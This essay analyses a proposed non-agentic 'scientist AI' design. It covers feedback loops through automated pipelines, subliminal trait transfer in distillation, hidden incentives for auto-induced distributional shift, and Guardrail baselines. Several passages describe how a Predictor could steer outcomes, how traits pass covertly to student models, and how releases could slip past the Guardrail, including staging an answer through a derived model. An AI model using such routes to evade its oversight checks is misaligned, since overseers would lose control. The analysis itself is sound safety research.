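The first term fits explanations to the recorded data Dₙ, and the second uses those explanations to make forecasts. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the explanations constant while the forecasts are being trained, so a forecast error cannot change the Predictor's beliefs about the past. The designers have not yet shown that this construction satisfies the stricter, formal version of their requirement.

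That formal version rests on a symmetry under relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every set of futures. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is just as likely to move towards a Predictor as towards its relabelled twin. A process that favoured Predictors for bringing about a particular future would fail, because swapping that future for an equally probable one would change which Predictors it favoured. The exact Bayesian posterior has the same symmetry, but so does a useless Predictor that answers 50 per cent to everything, because the property requires neutrality but not accuracy.

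In the designers' example, a marker moves along a number line one step at a time. It steps right with whatever probability the Predictor announces, provided that probability is between one quarter and three quarters. Any announcement in that range is therefore correct, so a Predictor with a preference could steer the marker wherever it liked. If the Predictor must treat left and right symmetrically, any lean to the right at −2 requires an equal lean to the left at +2. It then cannot steer the marker to +3 from every starting point, because that would require leaning right at both −2 and +2.

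It could still steer the marker to 0, which looks the same from either side. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say the protection is limited by how many symmetries the world has. They also concede that the formal requirement is hard to test from a system's answers. An auditor can check the training code for a forbidden reward, but that shows only whether the informal ban was followed, and how that ban relates to the formal requirement is still an open question.

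### Two boundaries, and what lies outside both

The 2026 design thus has one boundary around what a question removes and another around what training may learn from, and either can hold without the other. A company might ask its system only counterfactual questions, on the assumption that nobody reads the answers, and every month keep whichever version had led to the best results for its customers. The monthly choice would reward influence even though each answer described a world without it. Conversely, a Predictor properly trained on only a fixed dataset may give a forecast that fully includes its own effect on the vaccine supply, because the question it was asked did not remove that effect.

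The boundary can also cover a single question or all questions. When the Guardrail evaluates an answer for release, it compares giving that answer with staying silent on the same question, and keeps the rule for answering all other questions unchanged. The safety theorem compares the whole guarded system with one that never answers anything. The designers acknowledge that many releases, each acceptable by the first comparison, might add up to a large effect by the second, and say that anyone deploying the system must check or assume that this does not happen.

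Removing one answer leaves the rule for answering other questions unchanged, but it may change the answers people receive. If the system gives no answer about the vaccine today, the reader may not bring the delivery forward. Next week's question will then describe a smaller stock, so the system will answer it differently. Part of the effect of removing today's answer therefore comes through later answers that the system still gives.

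Both boundaries leave out readers, tools and other models. In the formal language, "the reader brings the delivery forward" and "the ordering software doubles the order" are ordinary statements with their own causes, and so is anything that a fine-tuned model tells a wholesaler. Silencing the system in a question changes these variables only as far as they depended on the silenced answer. Text from another model can enter the training data in the same way as a newspaper article, as a record that somebody or something made a claim. Under the definitions, even a program that automatically acts on every forecast is part of the outside world.

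The designers use "system" more broadly, defining an SAI System as the Scaffold together with the Predictor or Predictors it calls. They accept that such a system may be an agent even if no Predictor in it is one. But their safety argument covers only misalignment that arises within the Predictor. They leave agentic Scaffolds to future work and exclude deliberate misuse by people.

Bengio and colleagues also state their guarantee for a single Predictor, and leave open whether it would hold if several interacted. Their notation is similarly limited, since Q̃ₙ(y | x) specifies the dataset and the question but not who released the answer. Suppose two health services run the same Predictor behind different Scaffolds, and one publishes its shortage forecast while the other withholds it. Read literally, the definitions use one variable for both outcomes, which would have to equal both a number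 and "noprediction".

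## Do tools and automated pipelines belong to the system?

Bengio and colleagues leave automated programs outside the system. An engineer who maintains such a program might disagree, since the program may run on the same servers as the Scaffold and act before anyone has seen the forecast. Software also stores what it receives, so an answer can affect stock levels and later forecasts long after people have forgotten it.

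### How a stored forecast reaches a later question

This example returns to the vaccine, with new invented numbers. A health service uses software to order doses for December, and clinics have requested 6,000. With no doses on order, the risk of a shortage would be 60 per cent. Every 1,000 doses on order lower it by 2.5 percentage points, so the clinics' requests bring it down to 45 per cent.

In the first week of November the system forecasts 45 per cent. One program stores this number in a database. Another compares it with a threshold of 40 per cent and, because the forecast is higher, orders 10,000 extra doses. The stock record now shows 16,000 doses on order.

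A week later, the software writes the next question from a template that copies the stock record into the context. The record shows 16,000 doses on order, and the Predictor puts the risk at 20 per cent. If the first forecast had been 35 per cent, the software would not have placed the extra order, the record would show 6,000 doses, and the second forecast would be 45 per cent. The second forecast therefore depends on the first, even though the Predictor has no memory. If the software also cancelled extra orders whenever the forecast fell below 25 per cent, it would now cancel the 10,000 doses, and the third week's forecast would return to 45 per cent.

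Bengio and colleagues think the Predictor's lack of memory gives some protection against strategies that depend on carrying information from one question to the next. Here the stock record can carry that information, though the Predictor would still need an incentive to exploit the record.

The record also complicates the counterfactual question. Suppose that in the second week the health service asks how likely a shortage would be if none of the system's answers had ever had any influence. In that case the extra order would never have happened, but the context still lists 16,000 doses, which include it. If the Predictor uses that figure unadjusted, it will answer 20 per cent. To get 45 per cent, somebody has to subtract the extra doses or enter the record only in the actual half of a twin network. Both methods require knowing which doses the software ordered because of a forecast, which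 can't be worked out from the total. The software would have to log the forecast that triggered each order.

### Three places to cut

We could remove the system's influence at the Predictor's estimate, at the Scaffold's release, or at the last automatic step before the output reaches a person or the physical world, which here is the order to the supplier. Suppose the software also orders 4,000 doses as a precaution whenever no forecast arrives.

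| Where we cut | What we set | Doses on order | Risk of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nothing, and the system releases 45% | 16,000 | 20% |
| Predictor's estimate | A default estimate of 10% | 6,000 | 45% |
| Scaffold's release | "noprediction" | 10,000 | 35% |
| Order to the supplier | No order | 0 | 60% |

Cutting at the estimate removes only the information the Predictor supplied. The Scaffold still runs and releases the default, which the software treats like any other forecast. The Guardrail's separate estimate of harm also stays, unless we replace that too. Cutting at the release also removes whatever the Scaffold did to the estimate, such as choosing among several consistent answers. The ordering software stays in place and reacts to receiving no forecast. Cutting at the order removes everything the software would have ordered, for whatever reason.

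The choice of cut can determine whether the extra doses arrive. Suppose the health service adopts one of these cuts as its standard meaning of "no influence", and the system releases the resulting number. With a cut at the estimate, the system releases 45 per cent, the software orders the extra doses, and the actual risk falls to 20 per cent. With a cut at the release, it releases 35 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the software orders nothing extra. The software also doesn't place the precautionary order, which it places only when no forecast arrives, so the actual risk is 45 per cent. The forecast was too low because it assumed that the precautionary order would be placed.

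The 60 per cent figure has a different fault. Deleting the software's orders also deletes the clinics' requests, which pass through the software but have nothing to do with the system. A pipeline is a rule for handling many possible inputs, which may include requests, stock counts and another company's forecasts, so removing it removes its response to all of them. The figure would be of little use even to a health service planning to switch the software off, since its staff would then order the clinics' doses by hand.

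As with a human reader, it is usually better to keep the pipeline and cut only the arrow from the system's output to it. We still have to specify what the pipeline receives instead, which is why the table contains both 45 and 35. The calculation is easier than for a pharmacist, because an engineer can copy the program, replay the month's logged inputs with a different forecast, and see what it would have ordered. The replay is less reliable when the program's orders affect its later inputs. A supplier might have offered different terms on a smaller order, for example, but the log contains only the actual terms.

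### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

To find the last automatic step, we have to distinguish tools from people and other independent actors. Suppose a clerk must click to approve each order and has never refused one. It is not obvious whether the automation ends before or after her click.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent if it would act differently after learning that its actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and one time in four it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so a mouse that goes right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that has learned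 of the change will go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this criterion, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

The formal test uses a causal model in which every variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. The experimenter changes the mechanism of a variable that the candidate's action may affect, lets the candidate learn of the change, and observes whether the candidate's own rule changes. The experimenter then disconnects the action from its effects and repeats the change. If the candidate is an agent, its rule should no longer change in response, because its action no longer affects anything.

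In the vaccine example, suppose the supplier starts sending large orders to the back of the queue, so that ordering 10,000 extra doses makes a shortage more likely. A fixed threshold rule will keep ordering whenever the forecast exceeds 40 per cent. The rule is a tool because it responds to its input but not to a change in what its orders do. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater has begun to cool the room. They add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, the threshold rule together with the staff who chose 40 per cent also counts as an agent.

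Suppose the program resets its threshold every month to the value that would have minimized shortages and wasted doses. After some bad months it will order less often. It therefore meets the criterion over a year, but between resets it is as fixed as the simpler rule. A program that resets its threshold so that it orders in one week out of five also changes over time, but it would do so even if the supplier ignored its orders, so it fails the second part of the test.

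Engineers might try to avoid the problem by tuning the program on simulated shortages instead of real ones. Kenton and colleagues studied a similar design, a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its user. If developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model and therefore the system's recommendations. They conclude that such a system can still influence people in a goal-directed way, although an earlier analysis had judged the design safe. A shortage simulator fitted to past orders would have the same weakness.

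Self-tuning also makes the imagined world harder to construct. A fixed rule has the same threshold whatever we remove, but if the threshold depends on earlier results, removing last year's forecasts may change today's threshold. We then have to work out what it would have been.

The clerk meets the criterion, because she would presumably stop approving large orders if somebody told her that they now backfire. But nobody has told her, and she will approve every order this month. A forecast depends on what she will actually do, which the criterion doesn't test. If we end the pipeline at her click because she is a person, we end it at a step that doesn't affect which orders go through.

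In other cases the criterion gives no clear answer. For example, a program might query the Predictor for the risk with and without an order, then choose the option with the lower risk. Its code never changes, but once the context mentions the supplier's new policy, the Predictor's estimates change and so do the orders. The code alone is a tool, but together with the Predictor it behaves like an agent. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its algorithm wrongly assigns the decisions of the clerk and a self-tuning program to a single agent if both aim only to minimise shortages. The algorithm's result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the clerk makes the decision but is missing from the model, the algorithm may label the order as the decision.

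The criterion is therefore more useful for modelling a component than for deciding whether to remove it. It shows that a self-tuning pipeline may behave differently in the imagined world, but we can't use it to decide whether that pipeline belongs to the system.

### Patrols and the crime record

Predictive policing software has the same structure as the vaccine pipeline. It forecasts where crime will occur, the police send officers there, and the officers' reports go into the data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day, a ball drawn from the urn determines which district a single officer visits, and the ball is then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

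If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run share of each colour is random rather than equal, with odds that depend on the balls it started with. Starting from one ball of each colour, every share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. If an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the officer eventually visits only the second. Each visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes another visit more likely.

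Ensign and colleagues then used figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls in the urn, and had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to those rates would spend 56.7 per cent of their time in the first district. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the urn converged on sending patrols to the first district all the time. Adding crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it, and with these rates the formula in the paper gives the first district a long-run share of about 60 per cent.

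They also ran PredPol, a commercial forecasting program that the Los Angeles police were using, in 300 year-long simulations. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right share. They then filtered its input, so that each incident officers discovered in one district was kept with a probability equal to the other district's predicted share of crime. Suppose 90 per cent of patrols go to one of two districts with equal crime. The filter keeps a tenth of the incidents found there and nine-tenths of those found in the other district. Since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, the two districts then contribute equally. With this filter, PredPol's allocations fluctuated around the right share.

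These simulations are based on real data and assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. The loop appears even under this generous assumption, and the filter may fail if the assumption is false.

In this model the forecasts never change the amount of crime, only where officers look and therefore what the record contains. Earlier forecasts have already distorted that record, so asking for a forecast on the assumption that today's answer has no influence would not help. The filter corrects the distortion while leaving the officers and the residents' reports in place. Like the correction to the stock record, it needs a log of what the software did.

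### An accurate forecast and the wrong treatment

In medicine, acting on a forecast can change the outcome as well as the record. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses what can happen when hospitals treat patients only if a model's prediction exceeds a threshold. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has grown, and decides to treat only patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

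Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups are equally large:

| | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |

Before the change, the hospital treats everyone, and 60 per cent of the patients the model ranks higher survive, compared with 40 per cent of those it ranks lower. Afterwards, survival stays at 60 per cent in the higher-ranked group but falls to 20 per cent in the lower-ranked group. Doctors often judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because more of the lower-ranked patients die, so the model appears to have improved.

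A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual frequencies, would detect a change, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for a group in which 20 per cent now survive. But it would not show whether the change was good. A model also becomes miscalibrated if doctors give an effective drug to patients it predicts are at high risk of a heart attack, because fewer of them then have one. For their simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect, which means that it made no difference to survival.

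They also varied the size of the treatment effect and other quantities in simulated data. Even without extreme treatment effects, some models were harmful while their AUC stayed stable or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. The simulations show how easily the harm could arise, but they don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals.

Counterfactual questions do not prevent this harm. If a scientist AI estimates survival for a patient with a fast-growing tumour, assuming that its answer has no influence, the correct estimate is 40 per cent. This is because the hospital would otherwise have given her radiotherapy. Under the threshold rule, she is then denied the treatment because of that estimate. The hospital should have asked for her survival with and without radiotherapy, which would have given 40 and 20 per cent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues likewise recommend models that predict outcomes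 under each treatment.

The Guardrail might catch the problem, because for these patients release raises the risk of death from 60 to 80 per cent, an increase of about 1 in log-odds. But the Predictor can estimate this only if it has information that the hospital applies a threshold to its answers. A designer who leaves the pipeline outside the boundary must still give the Guardrail a description of it.

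A rigid rule can also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may worsen. ECMO may later improve enough to help them, but nobody will notice because none of them receives it. The record can also mislead when the forecast does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes "operative" prophecies, which change only how the predicted outcome comes about. A patient who would have died anyway may die after doctors withdraw treatment, and her death then seems to confirm that treatment was futile.

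*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This resembles the filter for crime reports, but the weighting works only if some uninfluenced outcomes remain. If every hospital follows the same rule, the only ones left may be those of patients whom doctors treated despite the forecast.

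## Do models distilled, fine-tuned or retrained from the system belong to it?

Hospitals that act on a model's forecasts also produce the records used to train the next model. The next model then carries effects of the earlier one, even if its developers never saw the earlier one's code. Other models are derived more directly. A company may copy a scientist AI's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and fine-tune the copy. It may also use distillation, which means training a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Whether these models lose their influence in the imagined world depends on how they came about, because silencing the system prevents some of them from being made and leaves others running.

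### Weights, answers and advice

In the vaccine example, silencing the system's outputs left a shortage risk of 0.64, because a wholesaler was still taking advice from a fine-tuned copy. Suppose the company had instead distilled the wholesaler's model from the system's published forecasts, which it could have done without access to the weights. Silencing the system today would not change that model, which the company finished months ago. But if nobody had ever received a forecast, the company could not have distilled the model.

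| What we remove | Risk if the wholesaler uses a fine-tuned copy | Risk if the wholesaler uses a distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from today onwards | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Every output since the system's launch | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Every output and the copying of weights | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both figures in the middle row rest on assumptions about the company. The 0.80 assumes that it would have made no model. If it would instead have distilled another forecaster, and the wholesaler would have acted on that model's advice with probability 0.3, the risk is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. The 0.64 assumes that the company would have copied the weights of a system that had never answered a question. It probably chose this system because the forecasts were good, so anyone who wants to keep the copy must hold the decision to copy fixed. If the company fine-tuned its copy on the system's answers, the copy derives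 from both the weights and the outputs, and removing the outputs would also change the copy's training.

The 2026 design covers only one of these routes. Setting all its deployed outputs to "noprediction" does not affect a copy of the weights. The Guardrail can assess any candidate action, including a decision to hand over the weights, but only if someone submits that action for assessment.

A scientist AI could also influence later models through advice. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues named helping to build more capable AI safely as one of its three main uses. A laboratory that follows its advice on training a new model may produce one that contains none of the system's weights or text. That model is not a derived model in the sense used here. But like a bridge built on the system's advice, it is still an effect of the system's answers, and silencing those answers from the start would change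 it.

### How a trait passes through unrelated numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. If the teacher has a bad habit, the student may therefore inherit it even when the developer leaves out every answer that shows the habit.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For one trait, they instructed a teacher model to love wolves and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these replies, without the instruction about wolves, and asked it 50 questions, such as what its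 favourite animal was, 100 times each. The share of replies that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent before the fine-tuning to 50.4 per cent afterwards in the most favourable setting for this prompt.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same model, and they had a mathematical reason to expect this. In simplified form, let θ be the weights that both start from, and θ + d the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. If d is small, the teacher's output on any prompt differs from the student's by about Jd, where J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The inner product of that direction with d is

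d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0,

so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. If the student starts from different weights, d no longer describes the difference between them and the argument fails. Even with shared weights, it doesn't show that the student moves far enough to behave differently.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait in the models' activations, the lists of values each layer produces as a model reads text. They averaged the shift in activations caused by the instruction about the trait, which gave a single vector. Adding this vector to an ordinary model's activations produced much of the preference without any instruction. When they removed it from the teacher while the teacher was writing its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. They also found that fine-tuning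 on the numbers installed a similar vector in the student. On this account, the effect should be weak between unrelated models, because different models represent the same concept with different vectors.

Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested that condition by changing what teacher and student had in common, using small open language models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers, they trained a control student on numbers from the unbiased base model. They then counted the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control.

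| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared starting model, but it is usually weak without one. In one of the exceptions, a run between models with different starting weights and data order, the gain was 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would presumably notice.

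The two groups disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W₀ in place and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its size. They found that the preference faded when r was very small or very large, and vanished when they adjusted all the weights directly. The preference also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of replies did so in 12.9 per cent when they removed the opening instruction it had seen in training. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model after adjusting all its weights. The disagreement may come from the models or the training settings, and for now it would be rash to assume that a particular student does or does not show the effect.

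Their second set of experiments is closer to the case of a scientist AI. The student wrote the text itself and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word or word fragment. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and among the Pythia models they compared most closely, a shared starting model gave no consistent advantage. A scientist AI also answers with probabilities, but it gives one number for each question, while the teachers in these experiments gave thousands at every step. Its student would therefore learn much less from each answer.

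Filtering the data by content only partly prevents the transfer of traits. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original preference in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A word filter would catch nothing in such a list, because no single entry is suspicious. In the experiments with probabilities, excluding the names of ten animals, in 43 different forms, from the training signal greatly reduced the transfer between copies of the same model but did not end it. More targeted filtering can work better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier research that traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different things, and found that leaving these out mostly removed the transfer. But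 finding those positions requires comparing teachers with different traits, which somebody who has only the published answers cannot do.

Testing the student only for the teacher's trait may miss changes in other traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how a teacher that prefers one colour shifts a student's preferences among 30 colours, and finds that the effects fall into clusters of related traits.

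All these traits are trivial, and most of the models are small. A trait that would matter in a scientist AI is something like a tendency to underestimate one kind of harm. If student models can acquire that tendency from the system's answers about the weather, then imagining a world without only its answers about harm would leave the tendency in every student that learned from the other answers. To remove it, we would have to suppose that the students never trained on any of the system's answers.

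The same findings matter if the scientist AI is itself trained from another model. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor must not start from an existing language model, but they would accept experiments that do as evidence about the approach. An experimental Predictor built this way would itself be a derived model. It would be trained further on records of who claimed what, but subliminal signals are not claims, and it is unclear whether this training would remove them.

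### Successors and the records they learn from

A successor that starts from new weights and is trained without any of its predecessor's text may still learn from a world that the predecessor changed. The 2026 design permits this, since observed effects of one Predictor's answers may enter the next one's dataset. In the bank example, the newspaper printed an alarm about every weak bank, which raised the chance of a run from 0.5 to 0.9. If the later dataset records the runs but not the alarms, a successor will learn that weak banks have runs nine times in ten. If it is then asked about a world in which nobody publishes a forecast, it will answer 0.9 instead of 0.5, even though its own answer has influenced nothing.

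HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions. They considered a model that its developers retrain after hospitals have used it, a model introduced after a different one, and two models used together. After retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly places at low risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the result by saying that the models impaired both themselves and each other.

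Suppose, for example, that 40 in 100 patients with a certain blood result die if doctors do nothing special. A model raises an alert for each of them, the doctors treat them, and only 10 die. A successor trained on the new records puts the risk at 10 per cent and raises no alert. If the doctors rely on it, 40 die again. Silencing either model now does not recover the 40 per cent figure, because the records already reflect the treatment. The questioner has to ask for the risk without the earlier alerts and the treatment that followed them, which requires records of both. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking which people a model's predictions have affected.

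In these cases the distortion is accidental. It would be more worrying if Predictors tended to shape the records in ways that suited their successors. Bengio and colleagues reply that each training run uses a fixed dataset, so it cannot reward a Predictor for manipulating data collected later. That is right for a single run, but people also choose between generations.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how such a choice can bring out an incentive that has no visible effect under ordinary training. In its simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random quantities, both with mean zero, and is scored by squared error. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second quantity, the first will be exactly zero in the next round and so perfectly predictable. Suppose both quantities normally have variance 1. A learner that doesn't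 influence the next round does best by predicting zero for both, which gives an expected error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts slightly above 0.5 for the second quantity adds about 0.25 to its expected error on that quantity but removes the error of 1 on the first, so its expected total is about 1.25.

Under ordinary training, the learners did not find the trick of making their own future easier to predict, because training adjusted each prediction to reduce only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often ended up using the trick. The measure of success was still prediction error, but the outer loop could favour learners that had used the trick to lower their later errors.

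A company would be running a similar outer loop if it built each new Predictor from the code and settings of whichever earlier one forecast best in use. The 2026 requirements forbid selection by consequences within a training process, but they do not cover customers' choices. Customers may leave a developer whose forecasts failed for one whose forecasts came true, including forecasts that came true because they were made. Those choices then determine which developers have the money to train a successor, and an auditor will not see this selection in the training code.

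Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, which they called context swapping. They moved the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner made its surroundings more predictable, the next learner there got the benefit. This nearly eliminated the behavior in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. For a scientist AI, context swapping would mean judging a Predictor in regions where it had never been used.

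### How much training text already comes from AI

Language models also train on text that earlier models wrote, usually without anyone planning it. Researchers have estimated how much of the web is AI-written, but they count different things. Pew Research Center classified pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use as training data. In July 2026, about 10 per cent of its sample showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The share was more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that these are not a random selection.

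Dolezal and colleagues, whose abstract appears in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), classified roughly 35 per cent of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The company Graphite estimates that about 50 per cent of new articles are written mainly by AI, and reports that this share hardly changed in the five quarters to early 2026. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 Europol report cited an estimate that 90 per cent of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. That estimate now looks far too high.

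The share of AI text also varies by type of site. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) puts it at about 10 per cent for .com addresses, 4.6 per cent for .org and about 1 per cent for .edu and .gov. The same method flagged 0.4 per cent of .gov pages and 1.1 per cent of .com pages in a crawl from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, so some of the low figures are probably false alarms. A developer could reduce the amount of AI text by relying on government and university pages, but these give a much narrower picture of the world.

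These estimates cover AI writing in general and do not measure how much came from any one system, which is a problem for anyone who wants to remove a particular scientist AI's writing from its successor's training data. The 2026 design records the source, venue and date of each claim. If a clinic publishes a page that a scientist AI wrote, the record will probably name the clinic, and five clinics that publish the same answer may look like five independent sources.

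### What the Guardrail should compare with

Derived models can change what the Guardrail permits, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Someone asks a scientist AI a dangerous question, and a model distilled from it already gives the answer to anybody who asks. The probability of harm is 0.10 if the scientist AI abstains and 0.11 if it answers, because a few more people will learn how to cause the harm. The excess in log-odds is

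ln(0.11/0.89) − ln(0.10/0.90) = 0.11.

Now remove the derived model from the baseline, so that harm without an answer has probability 0.01. The excess becomes

ln(0.11/0.89) − ln(0.01/0.99) = 2.50.

If the threshold is 0.5, the Guardrail releases the answer on the first calculation and withholds it on the second. The larger figure combines the effects of two decisions, which we can separate because differences in log-odds add up:

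| Decision | Harm without it | Harm with it | Excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the derived model operate | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Then release today's answer | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Both together | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.50 |

For the decision about today's answer, the baseline should include the derived model, because withholding the answer will not remove that model. A baseline of 0.01, which excludes the model, would make the Guardrail block answers that reduce the harm or don't affect it. Suppose the system could publish a warning that would halve the probability of harm, from 0.10 to 0.05. The warning lowers the log-odds by 0.75 relative to the actual baseline of 0.10, but it appears to raise them by 1.65 relative to 0.01, so the Guardrail would block it. The Guardrail would also block an answer about tomorrow's weather, which leaves the probability at 0.10 but would be counted as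 raising the log-odds by 2.40.

Removing the derived model from both sides of the comparison would be more consistent. The Guardrail would then estimate how dangerous the answer would be if nobody could get it elsewhere. That estimate is useful before anyone distils the system, but it is the wrong one to use once the answer is already available.

Still, there is a good reason to want the lower baseline. If every derived model becomes part of the background, each one makes the next release look less harmful. With a threshold of 0.2, sixteen steps that each add 0.15 to the log-odds of harm would raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.10 without the Guardrail blocking any of them. A developer who wanted to release a dangerous answer could also arrange for a derived model to give it first. The designers acknowledge that releases may add up, and derived models make the accumulation harder to reverse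 because they keep working after the original system stops answering.

The better remedy is to assess the derived model when somebody proposes to make it. The comparison is then between 0.01 and 0.10, and the excess of 2.40 would stop it under either threshold. A separate limit on total harm, measured against a world in which the system never answered anything, would help catch what single comparisons miss. That world contains no distilled models, but it still contains fine-tuned copies unless the definition of the limit also removes the copying of weights. If the total exceeds the limit, it makes sense to withdraw a derived model if that is still possible, because blocking harmless answers will not reduce the total.

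### Can anyone establish descent?

These rules depend on somebody knowing which models descend from the system. The developer will often know, because it sold a licence or made the derived model itself. But Anthropic reported in 2026 that others had distilled its models without permission, so a developer cannot assume that it knows of every derived model.

Descent through weights is the easier kind to test when an investigator can obtain both sets of weights. If a company used LoRA with rank 8, subtracting the original matrix from the modified one leaves a matrix of rank at most 8, whereas the difference from an unrelated model would have a rank in the hundreds or thousands. Adjusting all the weights destroys this pattern, but after light fine-tuning the two models would still be much closer than chance could explain. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also identifies which traits a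 student acquired, using only its LoRA update and not the data it learned from.

When an investigator can only question the suspected student, the developer needs to have prepared in advance. For example, the Scaffold could publish forecasts to three decimal places and choose the last digit by a secret rule, which changes each forecast by less than 0.01. On 200 published questions, an unrelated model would match the secret digit about 20 times, give or take 4. A model that matched it 60 times would almost certainly have learned from the published answers, though perhaps from someone else's copy. A company could erase this evidence by rounding the forecasts to two decimals before training.

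Similar behaviour is much weaker evidence that one model descends from another. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its replies before it had learned from any biased teacher. Two models trained on much the same web pages will also share many behaviours, even if neither descends from the other.

Even if a company can prove that a model was derived from the system, it still has to estimate how different that model would have been in the imagined world without the system. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest a way to do this. Tang and colleagues measured the influence of a teacher that had a particular preference by comparing its student with a control student, trained in the same way on data from a teacher without that preference. A company could likewise train a second copy of a small derived model without the scientist AI's answers to estimate what the wholesaler would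 have heard. It would have to decide what to train the copy on instead. If it used answers from another model that had itself learned from the scientist AI, the copy would retain part of the influence and the comparison would understate it.

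## Should other AI systems be removed too, and what does a wide boundary cost?

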